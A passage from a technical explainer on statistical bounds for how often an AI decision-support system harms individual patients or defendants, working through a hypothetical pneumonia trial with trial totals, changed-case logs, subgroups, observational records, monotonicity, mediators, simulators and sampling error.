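All these limits depend on the exclusion restriction, which can fail in many ways. Suppose the AI and the protocol both choose antibiotic A, but the nurses are so reassured by the AI that they check on the patient less often. If he gets worse overnight and nobody notices, the AI has harmed him without changing his antibiotic. Or suppose the AI needs an extra blood test before making a recommendation, so the patient gets his first dose an hour later than under the protocol. Even telling a patient that a computer chose his drug could make him trust the drug less and stop taking it early.

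The bail trial has similar weak points. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the assumption would fail if a judge told the arrested person about the recommendation and this changed the person's behavior. Their analysis also treats the decision as a choice between cash bail and a signature bond, but judges in Dane County also set the amount of cash bail and can require monitoring, drug tests or staying away from certain people. If the PSA led a judge to raise bail from $500 to $5,000, the decision would appear unchanged in the table, but the higher bail might keep the person in jail for months.

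One remedy is to record the action in more detail. Suppose the hospital finds that the AI and the protocol would have given different doses of the same antibiotic to another 1,000 patients, 70 of whom ended up in intensive care in the AI arm. Counting these as changed cases makes the exclusion restriction easier to believe, but it raises the upper limit from 2.4% to 3.1%.

Silent running also lets researchers test the restriction. If the AI has no effect except through the treatment it chooses, unchanged cases should do equally well in both arms. In the pneumonia trial they do, with 560 admissions in each arm. If there had been 600 in the AI arm, and chance couldn't explain the difference, the AI would have harmed at least 40 patients through something other than its choice of treatment. But equal numbers don't prove that the restriction holds, since delays might have harmed 40 patients while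 extra blood tests saved 40 others.

The hospital could also allow for some harm in unchanged cases and still keep a useful limit. If its doctors are confident that delays and lapses in monitoring account for no more than a tenth of the 560 bad outcomes, the AI harmed at most 240 + 56 = 296 patients, or about 3%. If they can't rule out that such effects account for all 560, the limit goes back to 8%. Habits that shift over months of use could also weaken the exclusion restriction after a trial has ended.

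### Systems that narrow the expert's choice

Some AI systems fall between giving advice and acting alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies a design in which the AI gives an expert a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and the expert has to choose from it. The AI scores every possible answer and always lists the one with the highest score. A threshold set by the designer determines how many others it lists. If the list has only one answer, the AI in effect decides alone, and if it has every possible answer, the expert does.

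A short list can help by removing wrong answers the expert might have chosen, but it can also remove the right one. Suppose an expert would correctly identify a bear in a blurred photograph without the list, but the list offers only "dog" and "cat", so the expert is certain to be wrong. If we count a wrong answer as the bad outcome, the list has caused harm in this case.

An expert might also be misled by a list that does include the right answer. Given all 16 possible answers, she might correctly choose "bear", but given only "bear" and "dog", she might look more closely at the ears and settle on "dog". The researchers assume this doesn't happen. Under their assumption, called counterfactual monotonicity, an expert who would choose the right answer from a longer list would also choose it from any shorter list that still includes it.

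Under this assumption, the AI harms an expert exactly when she would be right alone and the list leaves out the right answer. Researchers can therefore estimate the harm rate before deploying the system. They collect answers from experts working alone, run the AI on the same cases without showing anyone its lists, and count how often an expert was right but the AI's list left out her answer.

However, no experiment can verify counterfactual monotonicity, because nobody can answer the same question both with and without a list while everything else stays the same. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker assumption: for each case, shortening a list that includes the right answer never lowers the proportion of experts who get it right. Experiments can test this by giving lists of different lengths to different people. Under this assumption, the harm rate can be bounded but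 not calculated exactly.

Suppose experts working alone get 770 of 1,000 cases right. The AI's list leaves out the right answer in 20 cases, and the experts alone would have got 8 of these right. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the harm rate is 0.8%. Under the weaker assumption, 0.8% is only the lower limit. The list includes the right answer in the other 980 cases, and experts working alone get 218 of these wrong. With the list they get at most 218 wrong, but these needn't be the same cases, so the list could have caused harm in all 218. The upper limit is therefore (8 + 218)/1,000, or 22.6%. The gap between the two limits was often large in the researchers' experiments.

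To keep harm below a chosen cap, they use a method called conformal risk control. They take a sample of cases for which they know the right answer and what an expert working alone said, and try out different thresholds. For each threshold they count the harmed cases, k, among the n cases in the sample. They then choose the threshold with the shortest lists that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap.

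The 1 added to the numerator is a safety margin that treats the next case as certain to be harmed. With 199 cases and a cap of 5%, the threshold can allow at most 9 harmed cases, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. With a cap of 1%, it can allow only one. Longer lists are also safe, because they leave out the right answer less often.

If counterfactual monotonicity holds and new cases come from the same population as the sample, the expected harm rate for a new case is no higher than the cap. This guarantee is an average over the samples the researchers might have drawn, so an unlucky sample could still lead to a threshold whose harm rate exceeds the cap. It is also an average over people, so a system that meets a 1% cap overall might harm far more than 1% of some minority.

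The researchers tested the method on blurred and distorted photographs with 16 possible answers. One dataset contains 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had to choose from lists. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, every system that restricted the choice at all caused some harm. The method usually kept harm below the cap, but it was often more cautious than necessary, rejecting some thresholds that would have been safe.

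Limiting harm also reduced accuracy. On the most distorted photographs for which the researchers report results, people working alone were right about 77% of the time, and a well-chosen list raised their accuracy. But the lists that gave the highest accuracy caused too much harm to meet a 1% cap. A designer who kept that cap would have to use longer lists and accept more wrong answers overall. It is still unclear whether doctors would face the same trade-off, since both datasets use the same kind of photographs and every wrong answer counts as equally bad.

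## Which further data and assumptions narrow the bounds?

The hospital knows from its trial totals and log of changed cases that the AI harmed at most 2.4% of patients, provided the exclusion restriction holds. It still has no proof that the AI harmed anyone. Using facts recorded about each patient before treatment can raise the lower limit above zero and needs no assumption beyond randomization. Other ways of narrowing the range need stronger assumptions, and some come close to assuming the answer.

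### Baseline characteristics

Suppose the hospital gave every patient a severity score on arrival, and we split the patients into two halves by that score.

| Per 10,000 patients | Number | Intensive care under the protocol | Intensive care with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 250 (5%) |
| High-risk | 5,000 | 900 (18%) | 550 (11%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 800 (8%) |

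Low-risk patients did worse with the AI, so it must have harmed at least 5% − 2% = 3% of them. That is 150 patients, or 1.5% of everyone in the trial. The totals don't show this harm because high-risk patients gained more than low-risk patients lost.

Kallus proves the general result. Let p1(X) and p0(X) be the frequencies of the bad outcome, with the AI and under the comparator, among people with characteristics X. The sharp bounds are

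average of max(0, p1(X) − p0(X)) ≤ H ≤ average of min(p1(X), 1 − p0(X)),

where both averages run over everybody in the population.

The proof applies the trial-only limits within each group. Treatment was assigned at random regardless of severity, so apart from chance, the arms are exchangeable within both the low-risk and high-risk groups. Each group's harm rate therefore lies between the limits calculated from that group's arm risks. The overall harm rate is the average of the group harm rates, weighted by group size, so it lies between the same weighted averages of their lower and upper limits.

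These bounds are sharp because the groups don't constrain each other. For each group, we can fill in the table of four types to give any harm rate in that group's range, including either end. Combining the groups then gives a population whose harm rate is at either limit or anywhere in between, and each of these populations would have produced the same trial results.

For the hospital, the lower limit is half of 3% plus half of zero, or 1.5%. The upper limit is half of 5% plus half of 11%, which is still 8%. But the changed cases had already lowered the upper limit to 2.4%, so H is now between 1.5% and 2.4%. Since B is H plus the net benefit of 2%, the AI helped between 3.5% and 4.4% of patients. If the exclusion restriction were false, the upper limit of 2.4% would no longer be valid, but the lower limit of 1.5% would be.

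Kallus's theorem also applies when one rule for choosing between two treatments replaces another. People who would get the same treatment under both rules add nothing to either limit. This is the changed-case argument again. The exclusion restriction is built into his model because the outcome depends only on the treatment.

Baseline characteristics rarely lower the upper limit when bad outcomes are uncommon. In any group where p1(X) and p0(X) add up to less than 1, the upper limit is p1(X), and the average of p1(X) over all groups is just p1. To lower the limit, the hospital needs to find a group in which bad outcomes are so common that the two risks add up to more than 1. Suppose doctors could identify 400 high-risk patients of whom 90% need intensive care under the protocol and 60% with the AI. Only 40 of them would have done well under the protocol, so the AI can have harmed at most 40,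 rather than all 240 who need intensive care with the AI. The upper limit from the arm risks would fall from 800 to 600 patients per 10,000.

The lower limit can also miss harm, because it only picks up harm in a recognizable group that does worse on average with the AI. If the hospital used the AI only for high-risk patients and kept the protocol for everyone else, admissions would fall to 650 per 10,000 and the lower limit would return to zero. Kallus shows that the lower limit is always zero when each group gets the treatment that is better for it on average. The AI might still harm up to 550 high-risk patients, but these data could never show that it harmed any.

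The characteristics have to be ones that the AI can't affect. If the hospital grouped patients by their oxygen level on the third day, the AI might have changed who was in each group, and the arms would no longer be comparable within groups. If the groups are very small, some will do worse with the AI by chance alone, which pushes the estimated lower limit up.

### Records of what people chose

Hospitals often have records from outside the trial, where doctors chose whether to use the AI. Combining these records with trial data can narrow the bounds on harm. On their own, the records are poor evidence about average effects, because doctors may use the AI for patients who are likely to do well anyway.

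Tian and Pearl derived the combined bounds. Let p be the overall frequency of the bad outcome in the records. Then H is at least the largest of

0, p1 − p0, p − p0 and p1 − p,

and at most the smallest of

- p1,
- 1 − p0,
- the share who had the AI and did badly, plus the share who had the comparator and did well,
- p1 − p0, plus the share who had the AI and did well, plus the share who had the comparator and did badly.

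The first two upper limits come from the trial alone. The other two follow from where harmed and helped people can appear in the records. Anyone the AI would harm did badly if they had the AI and well if they had the comparator, which gives the third limit. Anyone the AI would help did well if they had the AI and badly if they had the comparator. This limits B, and adding p1 − p0 gives the fourth limit on H.

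The lower limit comes from comparing outcomes when doctors choose whether to use the AI with outcomes when every patient gets it or none does. Suppose that 7% of patients in the records, where doctors chose freely, needed intensive care, compared with 8% in the trial arm where everyone had the AI. Doctors must then have withheld the AI from some patients it would have harmed, who make up at least 1% of all patients. When the AI helps on average, the records raise the lower limit above zero only if outcomes under free choice were better than in both arms of the trial or worse than in both.

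The choice works like another baseline characteristic. The trial shows what share of the whole population would do badly under the comparator, and the records show what share chose the comparator and did badly. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share who chose the AI and would have done badly under the comparator, even though none of them had it. We can do the same for the AI, so we know both risks in both groups and can apply the trial-only limits within each. The records are useful here because of the same confounding that biases them as estimates of average effects. If people's choices were unrelated to how they would fare, the two groups would have identical risks and the records would add nothing.

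Li and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* calculates how much observational records can be expected to narrow the bounds, before anyone has collected them. The expected improvement is largest when p1 and p0 are both 50%, in which case each limit moves by 25 percentage points on average. The formulas give much less for the pneumonia trial, where the lower limit would rise by 3.6 points on average and the upper limit would fall by about 0.7.

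Even the 3.6 points is probably too optimistic. The calculation treats every value of p that the trial allows, from 0 to 18%, as equally likely, but doctors' choices are very unlikely to have prevented every admission to intensive care or nearly doubled the number. A value between 8% and 10% seems more plausible, and it would leave the lower limit unchanged.

Li and Pearl also give an invented vaccine example that shows what can go wrong. In the trial, 47% of vaccinated people and 52% of unvaccinated people catch a virus, so the vaccine protects between 5% and 52% of people. In the records, 660 of 1,500 people chose the vaccine, and 1,200 of the 1,500 caught the virus. Combining the trial with the records narrows the range to between 33% and 41%, and they conclude that the vaccine is effective.

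But the net benefit is only 5 percentage points, so the same figures imply that the vaccine causes infection in between 28% and 36% of people, which is hard to believe of any vaccine. A simpler explanation is that the records come from a worse outbreak, since 80% of people in them caught the virus, compared with about half in each arm of the trial. The formulas assume that the trial and the records describe the same population under the same conditions. If they do, the share of people in the records who had the treatment and did badly can't exceed p1, and the share who had the comparator and did badly can't exceed p0. The vaccine figures pass this partial check even though the two sources seem to differ, so passing it is only weak evidence that they match.

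### An example with four upper limits

Watson and Beckers give an example showing how much each further assumption narrows the bounds. They write 1 for recovery, so we swap their zeros and ones. In the trial, 51% of patients fail to recover with the treatment (p1) and 79% without it (p0), so the net benefit is 28%. The trial alone limits H to between 0 and 21%, because 21% would have recovered without the treatment.

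They then add records of 100 patients who chose for themselves:

| Per 100 patients | Recovered | Did not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the treatment | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Chose no treatment | 14 | 16 | 30 |

According to the trial, 21 of the 100 would have recovered without treatment. Of these, 14 are among the people who chose no treatment, so the other 7 must be among the 70 who chose it. The treatment can have harmed at most those 7. Similarly, 51 of the 100 would fail to recover with treatment, and 42 of them are among those who chose it. The other 9 must be among the 30 who didn't, and the treatment would harm at most those 9. The upper limit on H is therefore 7 + 9 = 16 of the 100, or 16%.

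Assumptions about how the treatment works lower it further:

| Data and assumptions | Lowest possible H | Highest possible H |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 | 21% |
| Trial and records | 0 | 16% |
| Trial, records and stochastic monotonicity | 0 | 11.5% |
| Trial, records and monotonicity | 0 | 0 |

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment moves everyone's outcome in the same direction or not at all. Tian and Pearl state it for a harmful exposure, where it means that the exposure never prevents the disease in anyone. This can be a sensible assumption about a poison. Under it, B is zero and H is exactly p1 − p0.

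An AI system that helps on average must have helped somebody, so it can only satisfy monotonicity in the other direction, which means that it never harms anyone. This assumes that H is zero without using the trial data, so a hospital can't use it to find out whether its AI harms patients.

Monotonicity is also unlikely when an AI replaces one choice of antibiotic with another, since some infections will respond to the first and some to the second. In the pneumonia trial, it fails in both directions. Admissions rose among low-risk patients, so the AI must have harmed some of them, and fell among high-risk patients, so it must have helped some of them.

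A narrower version of monotonicity, in which the AI never helps low-risk patients and never harms high-risk ones, would be consistent with those data and would make H exactly 1.5%. But the trial supports this value no more than any other between the limits. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) notes that monotonicity is hard to justify without further knowledge, because it concerns pairs of outcomes that nobody observes together.

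Stochastic monotonicity is the weaker assumption that the treatment never raises any patient's probability of a bad outcome. Watson and Beckers consider it in models where chance still affects the outcome after everything relevant about the patient is fixed. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of doing badly without the treatment and a 50% chance with it. In their model, the two outcomes are independent given these probabilities, so there is a 50% × 40% = 20% chance that he does badly with the treatment but would have done well without it. Stochastic monotonicity permits this possibility, which monotonicity would rule out.

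Within any group, the upper limit on the harm rate then becomes

p1(1 − p0) / (p1 + 1 − p0).

Among the 70 people who chose treatment in the example, 60% do badly with it and 10% would have done well without it. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.7, or about 8.6%, which is 6 people. For the 30 who chose no treatment, it gives about 5.5 people, so the total is about 11.5% of all 100. The stochastic monotonicity assumption never lowers the upper limit by more than half.

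In the populations that reach this upper limit, the treatment certainly rescues 21 of the 70 people who chose it, all of whom would certainly have done badly without it. The other 49 each have a 1 in 7 chance of recovering with or without the treatment. Each of them has a 6/7 × 1/7 chance of doing badly with it and well without it, which accounts for all 6 harmed people. So the treatment "harms" only people whose chance of recovery it doesn't change. Under this definition, comparing the old protocol with itself could also give a positive harm rate, if the outcome involved a fresh draw of chance each time. Anyone who uses these limits should decide whether they care about this kind of harm.

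The data can refute stochastic monotonicity, because the assumption implies that p, the rate of bad outcomes in the records, lies between p1 and p0. In the example, p is 58%, which is between 51% and 79%. Passing this test shows only that the treatment helps on average both among people who chose it and among those who didn't. The pneumonia trial fails a similar test, because admissions rose among low-risk patients. If the hospital had looked only at the totals, it could have applied the formula and lowered its upper limit from 8% to about 7.3% without noticing that the assumption was false.

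Watson and Beckers also consider a margin condition, which says that no patient's outcome is certain under either option. This condition can move both limits. If every pneumonia patient had at least a 1% chance of each outcome under each option, their theorem would put H between about 1% and 7.8% from the trial totals alone. The lower limit rises because even a patient who does well under the protocol has some chance of doing badly with the AI, though again that bad outcome may be due to chance rather than anything the AI did.

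In a test based on census data about education and income, using the right margin narrowed the range for one of these probabilities from 16 percentage points wide to 3. The researchers knew the right margin because they had built the model. In practice nobody knows it, and a margin that is too large can produce a range that excludes the true value.

### Intermediate outcomes

Trials often record what happens to patients between treatment and the final outcome. Suppose the hospital notes whether each patient has got worse by the third day. This happens to 20% of patients under the protocol and 15% with the AI. In both arms, 42% of those who got worse go to intensive care, and so do 2% of the others. The overall intensive care rates are then 10% under the protocol and 8% with the AI, as in the trial.

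To use them, we can assume that the AI affects admission only by changing who gets worse by day three. We also need the two steps to be independent, so that knowing how the AI would affect a patient's condition on day three tells us nothing about how that condition would affect his admission. Harm can then happen in two ways:

- The AI makes a patient worse who would otherwise have been stable, and getting worse is what sends him to intensive care. At most 15% × 42% = 6.3% of patients fit this description.
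- The AI keeps a patient stable who would otherwise have got worse, and he ends up in intensive care because he seemed stable. Perhaps the staff would have noticed an early decline and treated it. At most 20% × 2% = 0.4% of patients fit.

The upper limit on H falls from 8% to 6.7%, but the lower limit stays at zero. Dawid and colleagues prove that, in general, knowing how the steps work in a chain of yes-or-no steps can lower the upper limit but never changes the lower one, because the data are always consistent with a population in which each step affects everyone in the same direction.

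These assumptions are strong, and they improve the bound by only 1.3 percentage points. Frail patients might be more likely both to get worse on a wrong antibiotic and to need intensive care once they get worse. The two steps would then be dependent, and 6.7% would no longer be a safe limit. Part of the model can be tested, since patients in the same condition on day three should have the same admission rate in both arms. They do here, but frailty could still link the steps without affecting the result of this test.

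We can learn more about one person from intermediate outcomes when we know what happened to that person at each step. In Dawid and colleagues' example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one-third to two-thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. The probability that the medicine was the cause lies between 50% and 100%. Suppose the medicine works through a long chain of similar steps, and we see that every step went well for Ann. Even with infinitely many steps, the lower limit rises only to 58%.

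Learning that a step towards the harm didn't happen can be much more informative than learning that it did. Suppose the AI's decision can put a patient in intensive care only by making him worse by day three. If he was stable on day three, the decision didn't cause his admission. In general, data on intermediate outcomes can reduce the probability of causation to zero, but they can't raise it to one unless it was already one.

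The lower bound also depends on which step we observe. Dawid and colleagues imagine 121 dominoes in a row, where the first was knocked over and the last has fallen. The probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 46.1%. Finding that the second domino has fallen raises this bound only to 46.3%, because that domino was almost sure to fall anyway. Finding that the middle one has fallen raises it to 50.1%.

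Yan and colleagues use intermediate outcomes for a different purpose, to separate harm that passes through a particular step from harm that doesn't. For an AI system, that could mean separating harm from a changed antibiotic from harm caused by delays or by less careful monitoring. They must assume that, among similar people with the same treatment, the intermediate outcome is as good as random. Even with that assumption, the data only put bounds on each kind of harm.

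### Patient simulators

*Same Predictions, Different Harms*, a workshop paper by Qi and Xiong (2026), explains why counting harmed patients in a computer model may mean very little, even though the model can run the same simulated patient with the AI and without it.

In their example, each of two treatments sends a patient to one of three intermediate states, with equal probability. Whichever state the patient reaches, there is a 50% chance of a bad outcome. Two simulators could both reproduce these figures exactly and still disagree about harm:

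- In one simulator, every patient reaches the same state under both treatments. The outcome is then also the same, so H is zero.
- In the other, a patient who would reach state 1 under treatment A reaches state 2 under B. State 2 likewise goes with state 3, and state 3 with state 1. Each patient has at least one state that leads to a bad outcome and at least one that leads to a good outcome, with all six such patterns equally likely. Treatment A then harms one patient in three, compared with B.

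No trial of the two treatments could show which simulator is right, because both simulators match the results of each arm, including the share of patients who reach each state and do badly. A simulator produces one patient's outcomes under both treatments by reusing random numbers, and the programmer's choice of which numbers to reuse determines how those outcomes are paired. Checking the simulator's predictions against real data doesn't test that choice.

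The arm results alone allow H to be anywhere from 0 to 50%, but the three-state structure, if we believe it, still lowers the upper limit to one-third. In the second simulator, the three states form a circle, and each patient's state under B is the next one round from their state under A. The states can change from bad to good only once on the way round, so only one of the three moves can be from a bad state to a good one.

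Qi and Xiong then measure how quickly this gain disappears if the assumptions are slightly wrong. They introduce two "budgets". One, δ, limits how often the treatment changes the outcome of a patient who is in the same state either way. The other, ρ, limits the dependence between the stages. In the three-state example, the upper limit is the smaller of 1/2 and

1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2.

If the budgets add up to 0.1, the limit rises from 33% to 38%. If they add up to one-third, it returns to 50%, and the intermediate states no longer tighten it. Ordinary patient data generally can't reveal the size of either budget. Qi and Xiong also tested their method on two public simulators, one of which models sepsis. Its bounds were no tighter than those from a simpler calculation that compares states two at a time.

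### Choosing a value and varying it

When the data can't settle how outcomes pair up, researchers can express their uncertainty as a number, called a sensitivity parameter, and report the harm rate for a range of values. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* uses the correlation between Y(1) and Y(0) among people with the same characteristics. The paper points out that for a yes-or-no outcome, this one number and the arm risks determine the shares of all four types of person. If r is the correlation, then

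H = p1(1 − p0) − r × √[p1(1 − p1) p0(1 − p0)].

For the totals of the pneumonia trial, this gives:

| Correlation between Y(1) and Y(0) | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −0.10 (lowest possible) | 8% |
| 0 | 7.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% |
| 0.75 | 1.1% |
| 0.88 (highest possible) | 0 |

Frailty makes a positive correlation likely, but that alone only lowers the upper limit from 8% to 7.2%. To lower it much further, the hospital needs a reason to believe that the correlation is high. The data on changed cases provide one, because under the exclusion restriction, the 8,000 patients whose treatment didn't change have the same outcome either way. The limits of 1.5% and 2.4% correspond to correlations of about 0.70 and 0.59.

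Another approach calculates a single harm rate and then asks how wrong it could be. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) relies on an assumption about groups within one trial. Here it would say that, among patients who would do well under the protocol, the AI harms the same share in the low-risk group as in the high-risk group. Among patients who would do badly under the protocol, the share who also do badly with the AI must be the same in both groups too. The low-risk and high-risk results then give two equations with two unknowns:

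5% = 2% × (share ill either way among those ill under the protocol) + 98% × (share harmed among those well under the protocol)

11% = 18% × (the same first share) + 82% × (the same second share)

In the solution, the AI harms 4.25% of the patients who would have done well under the protocol. These patients make up 90% of the total, so H is about 3.8%. This is consistent with the data from the severity groups alone, which put H between 1.5% and 8%. But it is above 2.4%, the upper limit from the changed cases, so either the exclusion restriction is false or the groups differ in a way that the method assumes they don't.

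The sensitivity parameters in this method measure how far each group's shares differ from those in the whole population. Suppose that, among patients who would do well under the protocol, the share harmed is 1.5 percentage points higher in the low-risk group than overall, and correspondingly lower in the high-risk group. The harm rate then falls from 3.8% to 2.2%, which agrees with the changed cases. According to the paper, most violations will probably be weak, based on experience, but in this example a gap of 1.5 points lowers the estimated harm rate by more than two-fifths.

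Researchers can also combine many pieces of partial knowledge in one calculation. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) extends the linear programming method that Tian and Pearl used. Earlier methods usually needed a complete causal diagram, showing which variables affect which others. Xie and Li need only the parts that researchers are willing to defend, which they add to the linear program as constraints.

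The program can also combine figures from separate tables. For example, a hospital might know how the AI's results vary by age and how they vary by severity, but not how they vary by both together. In Xie and Li's simulations, bounds calculated this way were consistently narrower than those from earlier methods. Adding an intermediate outcome makes the bounds harder to compute, because its independence assumptions involve products of unknown quantities, so the problem is no longer linear.

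Adding a constraint can narrow the range even if the constraint is false, so a narrow range isn't evidence that the assumptions are right. Constraints can also be incompatible. If the hospital entered both the exclusion restriction and the assumption of equal shares across severity groups, one would require a harm rate of at most 2.4% and the other a harm rate of 3.8%. The program would find no solution, and the hospital would have to drop at least one of the two assumptions.

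## What do published trials of AI systems imply once sampling error is counted?

In published trials of AI systems, the harm rate could usually be anything from zero to slightly above the frequency of bad outcomes in the AI arm. Bigger trials would barely narrow that range. The lower limit rises above zero only if some group of patients did worse with the AI on average. But anyone who checks enough groups will find one that did, even if the AI has no effect.

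### Sampling error and the gap between the limits

Until now, we have treated the pneumonia trial as large enough to ignore sampling error. Suppose instead that it had 2,000 patients in each arm, and that 160 needed intensive care with the AI and 200 under the protocol. The arm risks are still 8% and 10%, but a repeat of the trial with new patients would give slightly different figures. The standard error (SE) measures how much the difference between the arms would typically vary from one repeat to another. With n1 patients in the AI arm and n0 in the comparator arm,

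SE of (p1 − p0) = √[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0].

For the hospital, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for the net benefit runs from 0.2% to 3.8%.

A confidence interval for the harm rate has to cover both ends of its range. As long as p1 and p0 add up to less than 1, the upper limit is p1, and its standard error is √[p1(1 − p1)/n1]. The interval then runs from

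max(0, p1 − p0 − 1.96 × SE of (p1 − p0)) to p1 + 1.96 × SE of p1.

Each end of the interval falls on the wrong side of the true limit it estimates in about 2.5% of trials. The interval therefore contains both true limits, and so the true harm rate, in at least about 95% of trials.

| Patients per arm | 95% interval for the net benefit | 95% interval for the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −2.0% to 6.0% | 0 to 10.7% |
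| 2,000 | 0.2% to 3.8% | 0 to 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% to 2.8% | 0 to 8.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9% to 2.1% | 0 to 8.1% |

Enrolling more patients makes the estimate of the average effect more precise but hardly narrows the limits on how often the AI causes harm. Logging the cases in which the AI changed the decision narrows these limits far more. With 2,000 patients in the AI arm, allowing for sampling error raises the upper limit obtained from the log from 2.4% to only 3.1%, provided the exclusion restriction holds.

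### How subgroups invent harm

Splitting the pneumonia patients by severity revealed harm that the totals hid, but splitting can also suggest harm where there is none. Suppose an AI has no effect on anyone, 10% of patients do badly either way, and researchers compare the arms in 50 subgroups with 100 patients per arm in each. Each arm of a subgroup will have 10 bad outcomes on average, but chance typically shifts that number by about 3 and the difference between the two arms by about 4. The AI arm will have more bad outcomes than the comparator arm in nearly half the subgroups.

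The formula for the lower limit adds up the excess in those subgroups and counts all the others as zero, so chance differences can't cancel out. If the difference between arms is normally distributed around zero, max(0, difference) averages about 0.4 standard errors. The standard error in this example is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/100), or 4.2 percentage points, so the estimated lower limit averages about 1.7% even though the true harm rate is zero.

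The usual confidence interval would not reveal the problem. Averaging over 50 subgroups reduces the standard error to about 0.35 percentage points, so a typical interval would run from 1.0% to 2.4% and seem to prove that the AI harmed at least 1 patient in 100. Dividing the same patients into 10 subgroups would lower the spurious estimate of harm to about 0.8%.

The hospital's own result holds up better. With 1,000 low-risk patients in each arm, 50 needed intensive care with the AI and 20 under the protocol. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 4.6. Sampling error therefore reduces the lower limit for all patients from 1.5% to 0.7%. The interval is valid only if the hospital chose the severity score and the cut-off before seeing the results. If its staff had tried 20 ways of dividing patients and reported the worst, the interval would mean very little.

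### Kallus's estimator

Researchers often don't know in advance which patients an AI might harm, and they may have dozens of characteristics to search through. Kallus lets them search without inventing harm, by using some patients to find the badly affected groups and different patients to measure the harm. The method, called cross-fitting, works as follows:

1. Divide the patients into several parts, say five.
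2. Set one part aside, and use the other four to learn which characteristics go with doing worse under the AI.
3. Flag the patients in the fifth part who have those characteristics, without looking at their outcomes.
4. Compare the flagged patients' outcomes in the two arms.
5. Repeat until every part has been set aside once, and average the results over all patients.

If each patient had an equal chance of being in either arm, the simplest version of the calculation gives a score of +2 to each flagged patient who did badly with the AI, −2 to each flagged patient who did badly under the comparator, and 0 to everyone else. (The number is 2 because only half the flagged patients are in each arm.) The average score is the estimated lower limit. If the hospital's flagged patients are the low-risk ones, the scores add up to 2 × 50 − 2 × 20 = 60, and the average over 4,000 patients is 1.5%, as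 before. Kallus's full version also predicts each patient's risk and subtracts what was predictable, which reduces the noise. The spread of the scores gives the standard error.

In the example with 50 subgroups and no effect, a subgroup that did badly by chance in four parts of the data is no more likely than any other to do badly in the fifth. On average, the flagged patients do equally well in both arms, so the estimate averages zero instead of 1.7%.

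The flags will sometimes be wrong, but errors widen the bounds without making them invalid. The true lower limit adds up the excess risk of everyone in a group that does worse with the AI. Leaving out such a group, or including one that does better with the AI, gives a figure that is too low on average, which is still a valid lower limit. The upper limit uses the smaller of p1(X) and 1 − p0(X) for each group, and choosing the wrong one gives a figure that is too high. These errors tend to have little effect, because they are most likely in groups where the two candidate values are nearly equal.

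Kallus calls this property double validity. It holds if either each patient's probability of receiving the AI or the predicted risks are correct. In a randomized trial, researchers know the probability because they set it. The guarantee applies to large samples, and the estimates still have sampling error.

Kallus tried the method on the French trial of job counselling, which compared standard benefits with publicly run and privately run counselling. The bad outcome was being without work after six months. When he added characteristics recorded beforehand, the lower limit on harm and the lower end of its confidence interval both rose above zero for a move from standard benefits to either kind of counselling, and for a move from private to public counselling. Some people would therefore have found work on standard benefits but not with counselling.

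Kallus used the original study's list of characteristics, so he didn't pick the ones that revealed harm. They predicted people's outcomes only weakly, and the bounds narrowed only a little. The method also can't identify which individuals were harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the group that does worse on average and describing how its members differ from everyone else.

### How many people are enough?

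*General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many people researchers need to estimate each limit to within a chosen margin. The bounds it considers combine a trial with records of people who chose for themselves. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 1,921 people in the trial and the same number in the records. An earlier method required 6,147 people in the trial.

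The smaller number comes from a worst-case calculation. An estimated proportion varies most from sample to sample when the true value is 50%. The most complicated of the upper limits combines both arm risks with one proportion from the records. If the trial has m people, split evenly between the arms, and the records cover n people, its margin of error is at most

1.96 × √[1/m + 1/(4n)].

Setting m equal to n and the margin to 0.05 gives 1,921.

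A 5-point margin of error is too wide for most serious outcomes, since the hospital's whole range is only 8 points wide. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a 1-point margin needs 25 times as many people, or about 48,000 in the trial and 48,000 in the records. Those numbers are for the worst case, and rarer outcomes need fewer people because they vary less. With the hospital's arm risks, about 6,300 patients per arm are enough to estimate p1 − p0 to within 1 point.

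In simulations, Cheng and colleagues found that the average error fell below 5 points with fewer than 300 people. But overestimates and underestimates cancel in their average, so a small average error doesn't mean a single study of that size would be accurate.

Cheng and colleagues also show that standard methods fail when two candidates for a limit are tied. The lower limit from a trial is the larger of zero and p1 − p0, so the two tie when the AI makes no difference on average. The estimate can then rise above zero but never fall below it, so its distribution is not bell-shaped. The ordinary bootstrap, which measures sampling error by repeatedly redrawing patients from the data, gives unreliable intervals in this case. They provide a numerical method for such cases, though they expect exact ties to be very rare.

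Near-ties matter in practice, however, because many AI trials find almost no average difference, as the Dane County bail trial did. The simple method given above for trial totals avoids the problem by calculating the interval for p1 − p0 before cutting it off at zero.

### Rare harms

If nobody in the AI arm has the bad outcome, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. It is better to calculate the bound directly. If each case has a probability p of ending badly, the chance of seeing no bad outcomes in 5,000 cases is (1 − p)^5000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.06%. We can therefore rule out rates above about 0.06% at 95% confidence. The harm rate can't exceed p1, so the same limit applies to it. It could still be as high as 0.06%, which would mean 60,000 people harmed in 100 million decisions.

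If a trial records no bad outcomes, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of AI cases. A trial would need about three million AI cases with no bad outcomes to bring that limit down to one in a million.

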